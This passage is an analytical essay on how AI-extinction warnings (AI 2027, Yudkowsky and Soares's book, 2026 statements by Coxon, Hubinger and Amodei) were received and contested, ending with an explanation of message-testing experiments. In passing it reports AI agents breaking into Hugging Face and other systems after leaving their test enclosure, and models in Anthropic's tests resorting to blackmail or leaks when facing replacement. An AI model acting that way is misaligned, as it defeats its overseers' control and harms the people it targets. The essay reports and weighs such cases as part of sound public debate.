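*AI 2027* spread much faster than its writers expected. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reports that almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks and that 166,000 watched one interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander. Team members spoke at Harvard and OpenAI, and Kokotajlo went on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show. A YouTube video about the scenario drew millions of views. The website count includes everyone who opened the page, however, and the scenario is long, so probably far fewer people read through to either ending.

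The book went on sale on 16 September 2025 and appeared on the *New York Times* bestseller list of 5 October. *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* named it among the best books of the year. Its place on the bestseller list suggests that buyers were fairly spread out, though it doesn't show how many copies they bought. A commenter on a prediction-market page, *Will Yudkowsky and Soares' book get on the NYT bestseller list*, explains that the newspaper requires sales across the country and from several retailers, so 10,000 online orders from one city would not be enough.

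Vice President JD Vance has said that he read *AI 2027*. Wong thinks the format helped the authors, because politicians can dismiss a short open letter more easily than a long report with data, appendices and footnotes.

### What reviewers objected to

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the only question that matters about the book is whether its claim is correct. Many reviewers thought Yudkowsky and Soares had not shown that it was. Jacob Aron wrote in *New Scientist* that their arguments were "superficially appealing but fatally flawed". Clara Collier makes the most detailed case in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*. She worries about superintelligence herself, so her criticism doesn't come from refusing to consider the danger.

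Collier mainly objects to how the book handles fast takeoff, the idea that AI will leap from below human ability to far above it. She argues that the authors need this idea to show that humanity gets only one attempt, yet they give it two sentences in the introduction and never defend it. If AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from the mistakes of weaker systems before they face a dangerous one. In reply to an earlier version of her essay, Yudkowsky said that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff.

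He is partly right. However slowly AI improves, some system will be the first that could defeat everyone, and nobody can fully rehearse that moment. But if the previous system was nearly as capable, engineers will already have learned a good deal from its failures. Gradual progress therefore does not remove the danger, but it makes the certainty in the title much harder to defend.

Collier also accuses the authors of using evidence only when it suits them. They rely heavily on the point that engineers grow AI rather than write it line by line, which ControlAI's staff found useful with British lawmakers. But Yudkowsky had already concluded in 2006 that AI would end up with alien values, when he expected programmers to write it by hand. Two arguments can lead to the same conclusion, but the authors needed to explain which one they were relying on.

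One of their examples of AI developing in strange ways is Sydney, the Bing chatbot persona that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023. Collier replies that jealousy is hardly alien and that developers have since made such outbursts very rare. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 would be a much better example of AI doing something nobody asked for. It also partly supports Collier, because investigators could study the agents involved afterwards and learn from them.

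Reason dismisses the book as a "daisy chain of thought experiments". Yudkowsky and Soares write, for example, that an AI would no more happen to create a future full of flourishing people than humans would happen to build houses containing a prime number of stones. This comparison illustrates indifference clearly, but it cannot show that an AI trained on human writing would be indifferent to humans. The objection therefore weakens the argument wherever a comparison is the only support. Elsewhere it applies only to the presentation. For instance, the book likens optimistic AI researchers to alchemists with grand theories, and Collier points out that real alchemists wrote precise, practical instructions. The mistake spoils the comparison, but the book's argument doesn't depend on it.

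Other reviewers found the book extreme. It calls for making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, while companies train their leading models on tens of thousands. This limit would be reasonable if superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, so its severity isn't evidence against the book's premises. But the premises need much stronger support than they would if the book only called for more research.

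Some critics focus on the authors' beliefs and associates. Dave Karpf's *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete* recommends Adam Becker's "scathing" review in *The Atlantic*, headlined "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". Becker had already written a book about Silicon Valley's visions of the future. According to *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), that book opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for immortality and something better than mansions with robot servants.

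A person can hope to live forever and still be right about AI, so this objection doesn't refute the argument. Collier calls herself a rationalist, as Yudkowsky's own circle does, and she still disagrees with him. But the authors' hopes matter to potential allies. The magazine Arc reports that the authors would ultimately like someone to build a safe superintelligence, and that they play this down to build a coalition. A religious conservative who opposes ever building one could work with them on a ban for now, but not indefinitely.

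According to Collier, Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz both recommended the book to general readers, although they are less certain than its authors. Alexander was not neutral, since he had worked on *AI 2027*. Collier argues that making people worry more about AI is not always useful, because different accounts of the danger call for different policies.

### Objections to the forecast

Critics of *AI 2027* were generally kinder, and some recommended it while disagreeing with it. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* recommends reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction shaped by "quasi-religious expectations". Yoshua Bengio noted that nobody has a crystal ball, but endorsed the scenario.

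The strongest objections concerned speed. *AI 2027* estimated that humans would need about a hundred years of research to reach full superintelligence, and that AI could do the same work in about one. The technologist Steve Newman replied that this requires almost every part of the research to go roughly 250 times faster. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work by that much but does not speed up the rest, the whole project goes less than ten times faster and still takes more than a decade.

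In reply, the AI Futures Project endorsed a comment by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that once AI is better than the best scientists at everything, no task has to wait for a human. That is a good answer to the concern about human tasks, but Greenblatt conceded that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still matter a great deal. Newman's objection therefore casts doubt on the scenario's timetable, but the same events could still happen more slowly.

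Others criticized the forecasting model behind the dates, which could include the assumption that each doubling in the length of the tasks AI can do takes less time than the last. Peter Johnson complained that with this assumption even "a sloth with an abacus" would become human-level AI within a few years. A blogger called titotal later published a longer critique. Lifland told AXRP that the team changed the model in response to some of titotal's points, but he rejected the idea that such forecasts have little value.

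### The cost of a year in the title

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to arrive, but that it would probably arrive later. These views are consistent. Suppose a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30 per cent chance of delaying AI. A writer who always picks the most likely next event will leave out all three, but if they are independent, there is about a 66 per cent chance that at least one will delay AI. A story written this way will therefore usually have AI arrive too early.

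When *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo thought human-level AI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, and Lifland thought it had the same chance by 2031. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* observed that apparently nobody involved expected things to go as fast as the story. Lifland explained that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. He accepts that the title helped fix readers' attention on the year, more than the team had expected.

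By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimate had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to the start of 2035. *The Guardian* reported that a leading expert had pushed back his date for the "possible destruction of humanity". *Inc* said Kokotajlo had predicted this for 2027, although the bioweapon in the scenario kills no one until 2030. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that reporters had exaggerated the change by comparing the forecasters' old most likely year with their new medians. Some reporters had also attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo.

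These complaints are fair, but the critics were right about the direction of the change. Lifland's median shifted later by about three and a half years in nine months. Kokotajlo's has been steadier, staying between 2027 and 2030 since late 2020. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

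| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The authors graded their own predictions, which gave them a reason to be generous, but they used the harsher of two methods. The other method, averaging the individual predictions, would have given a higher score of 75 per cent. They also admitted that one passage they marked as correct had already been true when they published it.

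The most damaging result concerned how much AI speeds up AI research, the number that drives the plot. The authors decided that they had overestimated it from the beginning. By their revised figures, the speedup at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally estimated for the start of the story. Their best result was for revenue. One of the graders wrote on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further ahead of the forecast.

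At 65 per cent of the predicted speed, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A delay of that size would make a headline date look badly wrong, but it would matter little to a government that has to prepare.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoided this kind of embarrassment because their prediction, as the "if" in their title signals, is conditional and has no date. The passage of time can't prove them wrong, but it also gives readers no way to check how well the prediction is holding up. Yudkowsky did once make a prediction that could be checked, that AI would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein. Collier points out that it has now spent years there.

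Newspapers largely ignored the hedges in *AI 2027*'s footnotes and in interviews about it. The hedges seem to have worked better with specialists, some of whom praised the scenario while doubting the dates. Yudkowsky and Soares failed to persuade Collier, who shares their basic worry, mainly because they claimed more than they had argued for. Finding out which tone works better on the general public requires controlled experiments. The AI Futures Project still uses dates, and called its next scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*.

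### Looking for an effect

It is hard to show that either work changed public opinion. A survey of the book's buyers would not show this, because people who already fear AI are more likely to buy a book with that title. Researchers would have to give copies to randomly chosen people and question them again months later, alongside a similar group who had not received one. *AI 2027* predicted that only 4 per cent of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll, even after AI had become an expert hacker.

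Influence on policy should leave more evidence, such as a draft law that borrows a proposal or a politician who changes position and explains why. Vance read the scenario, but that is not enough to show influence, since the administration he serves went on to challenge state AI laws. Glenn Beck is a more promising case. He interviewed Kokotajlo in the spring of 2025 and signed the call to prohibit superintelligence that October, but the scenario can't be credited without knowing what he thought before the interview. ControlAI's campaign in Britain began in 2024, before the scenario and the book were published, so neither can have started it.

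Both works may have had more effect on people's careers. Lifland told AXRP that people who enter AI safety because of *AI 2027* probably understand the danger more clearly than those who arrive by other routes, but he gave no numbers. Training programmes could measure this effect by asking applicants what they had read. The results might take years to appear. Jacob Coxon, for example, read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, long before he resigned from Anthropic.

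## The insider warnings of 2026 and the charge of advertising

Yudkowsky and Soares warned from outside the AI companies, and Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI when he published his scenario. In 2026 the most widely heard warnings came from people who worked at the companies or had just resigned. Insiders know more than outsiders about the newest systems. They also tend to own shares whose value depends on how powerful people think those systems are, so sceptics accused them of advertising.

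### A model the public could not use

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer it to the general public. The company said that Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that criminals could do great damage with such a tool. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in it first.

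Some people suspected a publicity stunt, because calling a product too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive. Critics had similarly accused OpenAI of seeking attention in February 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released the full model that November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

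GPT-2 shows that a company can overestimate a danger, but it is weaker evidence of bad faith. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, helped develop GPT-2. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that Amodei, while at OpenAI, constantly told colleagues that their work was too dangerous to release. Someone who says this to colleagues, even though it mostly annoys them, probably believes it.

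Outsiders could also test Anthropic's claim about Mythos much more easily than OpenAI's claim about GPT-2, because hacking is a skill that can be measured directly, while the spread of fake news depends on how society reacts. Mythos solved 73 per cent of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company.

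These results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was unusually good at hacking. They don't show whether the company had to restrict it. The restriction may have impressed customers, whatever its purpose.

Two months later, news reports claimed that Anthropic had called for a pause in AI development. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, the technology writer Karl Bode called this "a lot of free marketing" and pointed out that the company's blog post was mostly about software that can build other software. He was partly criticizing reporters, who had made the post sound more alarming than it was.

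Then, over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into the computer systems of real organisations. Fortune (2026) writes that when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, AI was mostly "a story of astonishment". By September 2026, people who heard that AI might escape human control could think of recent examples.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and added that this was not a marketing stunt.

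Stanciuc points out that Coxon's argument was more specific than most summaries of it. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition, not fake. He said researchers continue because they expect a rival to go faster if they stop, and he argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right. He personally put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The post had 37.2 million views when Marcus reproduced it on 10 September. Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could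 happen in the next few years, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes both men.

Television interviews began at once. On 9 September, Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon on CNN, and Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay of about 3,800 words. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, though he expected that progress would still seem fast. He proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies, coordinating the pace of work among the companies, and eventually cooperating worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else.

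Cooper interviewed Amodei the same weekend, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and that he was uneasy about leaving such powerful technology to a few private companies.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the essay, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Hindustan Times reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

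It is unclear why Coxon's resignation set this off when Joe Benton's had not. Benton had left Anthropic's safety team only weeks earlier, and later wrote that "we may not survive this". Coxon was a 27-year-old who trained models and had no particular reputation as a campaigner. Friends and a public relations firm helped Coxon, which may explain part of the difference. Hubinger's reply may also explain part of it, because it gave reporters a current employee and a number to quote.

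### How "could" became a deadline

Within two weeks, people were linking that number to the wrong date. The original statements differ in ways that are easy to lose in retelling.

| Speaker | Outcome | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all" | None given | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Marks | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | None given | Could be the next few years |
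| Amodei | Something going wrong | Very low or higher, depending on what people do | None given |

The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) opens by asking why anyone should pay into a pension when there is a more than 10 per cent chance that everyone will be dead by the next football World Cup. The column attributes this "specific forecast" to a whistleblower at Anthropic, but nobody at Anthropic had made it. The forecast combines Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's date.

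The mistake makes the forecast much more frightening. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 per cent chance over ten years would mean only about a 4 per cent chance by the summer of 2030. If the risk grows as AI improves, the chance by then would be lower still.

The dates were also misreported in the other direction. According to the transcript of NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026), the presenter Ayesha Rascoe said on 13 September that Coxon had claimed the companies could threaten humanity "within a decade", which is the period Hubinger gave. She also called Coxon a safety researcher, although he had worked on pretraining.

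Coxon's wording contributed to this confusion. "Could" covers a chance of one in three or one in a million, so listeners wanted a figure, and the only one available was someone else's. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, argues that a date adds a further claim to a warning. A forecaster who predicts extinction by 2030 needs separate arguments that, by then, AI will have dangerous abilities, someone will deploy it, it will defeat every safeguard and it will kill everyone.

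Few interviewers asked what the estimates were based on. When Hinton endorsed Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate on *Newsnight*, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered, "Wow. Oh my god." She could have asked where the figure came from, or what evidence would persuade Hinton to lower it to 1 per cent. Those questions would have helped viewers judge the estimate however he answered, and a good answer would have made it more credible.

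Cooper asked Coxon why he had gone public and whether calls for regulation were "lip service". These are reasonable questions about motives, but they don't help a viewer judge the danger. Coxon did tell Cooper that nobody needed to worry about AI wiping out the world yet, according to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026). The phrase "could grow" in the headline of CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough* (2026) also implies that AI is not yet smart enough to kill people.

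Cooper asked Amodei what probability he would give, and Amodei refused to name one. He said a single percentage makes the future sound like "a roll of the dice" when it depends on what companies and governments choose to do. He has a point, but he could have given one figure for a world that slows down and another for a world that doesn't. Without them, viewers can't tell how much he thinks his own proposal would help.

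Rascoe interviewed a critic, Thomas Dekeyser of the University of Southampton. She told listeners that Anthropic gives money to NPR, and she asked what harm AI is already doing, two things that others neglected. Dekeyser named data centres that raise people's bills and leave some without clean water. Despite NPR's headline, she never asked him whether AI could kill everyone.

Coxon gave the most informative answer nearly a month later, on *The Daily Show*. RadarOnline's *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026) reports that he told Jon Stewart that people at Anthropic ask themselves whether the model they train in a year's time will be capable of taking over the world. Their current answer, he said, is "probably not". Stewart said he was "dumbstruck". RadarOnline is a gossip site and was paraphrasing Coxon. If the paraphrase is accurate, he described a judgement about one model in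 one year, which is far easier to check than a remark about the end of the decade.

In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026), the media columnist Hugh Linehan complained that coverage left the public "uncomfortably short on answers". The news site Zeteo, for example, ran an essay by Nate Soares on why the threat is real and, a day later, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* by the technology critic Paris Marx. Readers get both sides this way, but they may learn only that people disagree if the two writers never have to answer each other.

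### Whose expertise counts

Writing in Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked why anyone should trust Coxon and Hubinger on this subject. He said most assumed that the people making the technology must know best. He thinks the industry has spent years encouraging the belief that only its own geniuses can understand what they create. He agrees with Emily Bender that many other kinds of expert should be heard.

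Marcus makes the most useful version of this argument because he divides Coxon's claims into two groups. The first group is about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. Coxon can testify to that because he spent about three years at the two companies, and Hubinger's reply supported him. The second group is about how wars are fought and how a species might be wiped out, which nobody learns by training language models. Marcus complains that the media rarely distinguish between the two groups.

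Hinton's Nobel Prize is a reason to listen to him on how AI learns, but it doesn't make him an authority on viruses. After hearing him on human extinction, an interviewer could therefore ask a specialist in epidemics whether any disease could kill everyone, including people on remote islands.

Ball went further in an earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). According to its standfirst, most predictions by people in AI have been wrong, and working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. The field's early record supports him. Some researchers in the 1950s expected machines with human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades, but a computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997.

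But outsiders have also been wrong, often in the opposite direction. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, Alexander recalls a 2022 argument about whether larger models would overcome the simple mistakes of GPT-3, which could not reliably add one trophy to two. Pinker guessed they wouldn't, but GPT-4 soon did. The next year Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Anyone who discounts insiders for their bad predictions should discount sceptics like Pinker too.

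### Forecasts as prophecies

Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, says forecasts of human extinction from AI are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to that outcome. He objects to people presenting them as quantitative estimates by qualified experts. Michael Hiltzik quotes him in the Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026).

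In 2025 Vermeer and his colleagues examined three ways in which AI might help to kill everyone: nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that extinction "cannot be ruled out", but that anyone attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints. Hiltzik adds that they thought it probably should be ruled out, but that is a stronger conclusion than any in the sentences he quotes from them.

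The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, and that what people want affects what they predict. In one exercise, nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5 per cent chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. In another, 89 specialist forecasters and other experts gave only a 2.1 per cent chance of even a disaster killing a tenth of the population by 2100. Véliz concludes that the estimates are "all over the place because we are clueless". She also thinks the lower estimates are probably closer to the truth, but if nobody has any idea, she has no grounds for preferring them. That degree of uncertainty undermines a confident "no" as much as a confident "10 per cent".

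Jerry Kaplan, a technologist who teaches at Stanford, is more dismissive. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that people take from films, and puts it in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow. But companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop AI, and no one is making a similar effort to bring aliens to Earth.

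TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* compares the warnings with earlier panics. Newspapers in the 1940s warned that the computer, a "controlled monster", might soon be in control. Later panics concerned "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying machines would consume the living world, and "Frankenfood", a joke about genetically modified crops in a letter to *The New York Times*. The column cites research by George Gaskell which found that the amount of news coverage, rather than the actual risk, predicted how afraid people were. That finding is a good reason not to treat public alarm as evidence of danger. The list of panics is weaker evidence because it includes only warnings that came to nothing. An equally long list could be made of warnings that people should have heeded, such as those about asbestos. The column also acknowledges that alarm from a technology's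 own makers is new.

Hiltzik argues that people, not machines, caused the summer's break-ins. OpenAI switched off safeguards before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and other companies left systems to run unattended. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell likewise blames "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". They are right about the blame, but it doesn't follow that the systems are still under their handlers' control, as Hiltzik also claims. The companies can be to blame precisely because they failed to control their systems.

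### The missing last step

Marcus's main objection is that he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how AI would kill everyone. He argues that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not simply be unplugged, a campaigner would still have to show how this leads to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares made the best attempt in their book, but he finds that part of it weak.

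The usual reply to Marcus's objection is that a beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. That is a good answer to anyone who demands the exact plan. But the rules of chess define losing, while AI might defeat humanity without causing its extinction. Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, thinks even an AI that took over would probably leave some people alive. So Marcus's objection is much stronger against predictions of extinction than against predictions of loss of control.

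In Jacobin, Richard Seymour attacks an earlier step in the argument. He argues that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. In his view, researchers speak of goals because it helps them predict what the model will do, but then treat these goals as real causes that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on. This is a fair warning about loose language, but it doesn't remove the danger, because a system can do harm without having goals, as a thermostat does when it overheats a house. Whether or not OpenAI's agents had goals of their own, they broke out of their enclosure to look for help with a test they had to pass, which nobody had asked them to do.

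Pinker doubts that superintelligence makes sense, because he thinks intelligence is a collection of separate skills, not a single quantity that can keep growing. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 at practically everything, and cites a study in which one general factor explained about 80 per cent of the differences in models' test scores. Whatever one calls this factor, it has gone up. That answers Pinker's doubt about whether AI can keep getting more capable, but capable systems might still follow instructions.

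There is decent evidence for the early steps of the warning, though very little for the last, so sceptics who say there is no evidence at all go too far. Davila Montenegro, a physicist who rejects the deadline of 2030, describes tests in June 2025 in which Anthropic put 16 models in charge of tasks at imaginary companies. When the models faced replacement or a conflict between goals, some resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential information. The researchers had deliberately left them few harmless options. Tests like these show that a failure can happen, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use, and they provide even less evidence about extinction.

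Marcus, too, has warned about AI, telling Fox Business on 5 October that it would lead to deaths and that the White House's reliance on self-regulation was inadequate (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

### The advertising argument at its strongest

Vice traces "criti-hype" to an essay by Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". By this definition, the term fits a journalist who repeats Hubinger's 10 per cent without questioning it better than it fits Hubinger. An employee who exaggerates what his company can build is just producing hype, while the journalist is supposed to be a critic of the company and has accepted its view of its own power.

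Seymour and Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, both avoid a crude form of the advertising argument, which is that Coxon and Amodei invented the danger to raise the share price. Seymour says he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Serazio writes that their warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not".

Their argument starts from the industry's need for money. AI companies spend enormous sums on computing before they know whether customers will pay enough to cover it. They therefore need investors to believe that the technology will change everything, and warnings of extinction encourage that belief. Serazio notes that the pause letter of March 2023 made much the same plea as Coxon, and that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed. Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, likewise describes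 a self-reinforcing hype cycle.

Suppose ten founders seek funding. Five honestly believe that AI could end the world, and the other five think it will improve spreadsheets. If investors prefer the first five, the industry's leaders a few years later will be people who sincerely talk about the end of the world, without anyone having to plan it.

Seymour adds that the fear also justifies the work, on the argument that careless people will build superintelligence if careful people don't, so the careful people need more money. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* draws the harshest conclusion, that insiders want everyone to stop asking whether to build such a system and start asking how. This was a plausible reading of Coxon and Hubinger's posts when they appeared, but it fits Amodei's essay badly, since he asked the whole industry to slow down.

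### Alexander's reply

Alexander calls all such stories "clearly false". He argues that AI experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

His evidence is strongest on sincerity. Amodei's fears go back to 2013, well before he had anything to sell. Several people have also risked or given up money to give a warning. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although he stood to lose about $2 million in shares. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares there, according to RadarOnline. If he had been trying to make money from his warning, he would surely have waited. He does still own shares in OpenAI, which would benefit if fear of AI raised the value of AI companies.

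None of this answers Serazio or Seymour, who had already granted that the warnings are sincere. Alexander refutes the claim that executives are pretending, but Serazio's claim is about what happens when they are sincere. Amodei's fear in 2013 even fits the story of the ten founders, in which investors pick people who were worried all along.

Serazio's argument depends on warnings bringing in money, but there is little evidence that they do. Investment rose after the pause letter, but ChatGPT's success could also explain that. Marcus asserts that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time someone predicts doom, but he gives no figures that separate the effect of the predictions from that of better products.

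Serazio's own research counts against the charge that the warnings are advertising. He studied more than seventy television advertisements for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering people in business. The companies offer to organise book clubs and write children's fan letters. In the advertising they pay for, they apparently don't expect talk of extinction to sell AI. Serazio could answer that the advertisements are aimed at customers and the warnings at investors, but his remark that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails is about what would appeal to customers.

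Huang's reaction is also hard to explain. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI company and gains as much as anyone from the belief that AI is immensely powerful. If talk of extinction were good for business, he should have welcomed it, but he called it irresponsible. Perhaps he feared regulation more than he valued the publicity. If so, warnings can cost the industry money as well as bring it in, and nobody has worked out which effect is larger.

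Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that a leaked copy of Anthropic's prospectus, which described the company to potential shareholders, warned of "existential risks to humanity". Hiltzik suggests three explanations: prudence, "doom-bragging", and a wish to distract investors from an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion. Prudence is the most likely, because American companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks, and an investor could sue if Anthropic left out a danger that its chief executive had described on CNN. The warning would have been useless as a distraction, because the loss was in the same document.

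Researchers could get better evidence once an AI company's shares trade publicly, by checking whether the price tends to rise or fall on days when its executives give a new warning. They would have to leave out days with other news about the company. They could also easily show business customers a description of an AI product with or without its maker's warning about extinction, and ask how much they would pay.

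### Taking the warning at its word

A warning can be sincere or insincere, profitable or unprofitable, and true or false, in any combination. Coxon's warning was almost certainly sincere, and its effect on the industry's income is unknown, but whether AI will kill everyone does not depend on his sincerity or on the industry's income.

Some critics object without needing to settle any of this. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes the argument in its title. Newport was shocked that employees of an American company would say they might accidentally kill everyone and then carry on working. He elsewhere calls superintelligence a fairy tale, but his position is consistent because he is condemning them for what they believe they are doing, just as one could condemn a man for firing what he thinks is a loaded gun into a crowd even if the gun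 is empty.

Insiders argue that stopping alone would hand the lead to whoever worries least. Stanciuc calls this a trap rather than hypocrisy. The argument is serious, but anyone who wants to keep a well-paid job could also make it, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference. They can watch whether the companies support rules that would bind all of them at once, since such rules would remove the excuse. Newport argues that slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would not hold up AI in general, because many of the most impressive systems, such as those that predict protein shapes or drive cars, have little to do with chatbots. Someone who thinks the warnings are nonsense could therefore still support the slowdown that Amodei asked for.

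## What experiments on messages have found

Some campaigners who fear AI want to tell people plainly that it could kill everyone, while others would rather talk about jobs and children. They can settle part of this disagreement with a message test, an experiment in which researchers show randomly assigned groups different texts or videos and compare their answers afterward.

### How a message test works

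Suppose a researcher randomly splits 400 people into two equal groups. One group reads an article warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the other, the control group, reads an article of the same length about gardening. Everyone then rates the danger from AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The people who read the warning average 4.6 and the control group averages 4.2. The treatment effect is the difference between the two averages, 0.4 points.

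Some of that difference could be due to chance, since the split may have put more worried people in one group. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is common on such a scale, the margin of error is 1.96 × 1.5 × √(1/200 + 1/200), or about 0.3 points. The true effect is probably between 0.1 and 0.7 points. With only 50 people in each group, the margin would be about 0.6 points, and the same result would be compatible with no effect.

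Many researchers leave out the control group and question the same people before and after they read. Suppose both groups in the example had started at 3.9. The scores of the people who read the warning would then have risen by 0.7 points, and the gardening group's by 0.3. Perhaps the first round of questions set people thinking, or they guessed what the researcher hoped to hear. Without the control group, the researcher would attribute the full 0.7 points to the article.

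### Who tested what

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on headlines had a control group, as did an Oxford master's student's experiment on fearful and hopeful articles. Several other teams had no control group. The campaign group Existential Risk Observatory describes its surveys of Americans and Dutch people in *Paper Summary*. The research group AI Impacts tested short written arguments in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a packet of alarming articles in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a talk in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between messages in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*.

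| Test | Participants | Material | Comparison | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 Americans and Dutch people, in ten surveys of 50 | A news article or video about AI and extinction | Same people, before and after | Estimated chance that AI causes extinction within a century |
| AI Impacts | About 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round | One of eleven short arguments | Same people, before and after, with one dummy argument | Estimated chance of extinction or severe disempowerment |
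| Oxford dissertation | 1,200 Americans | A fearful, hopeful or mixed article | Randomly assigned control group | Rating of the risk, support for regulation and for a pause |
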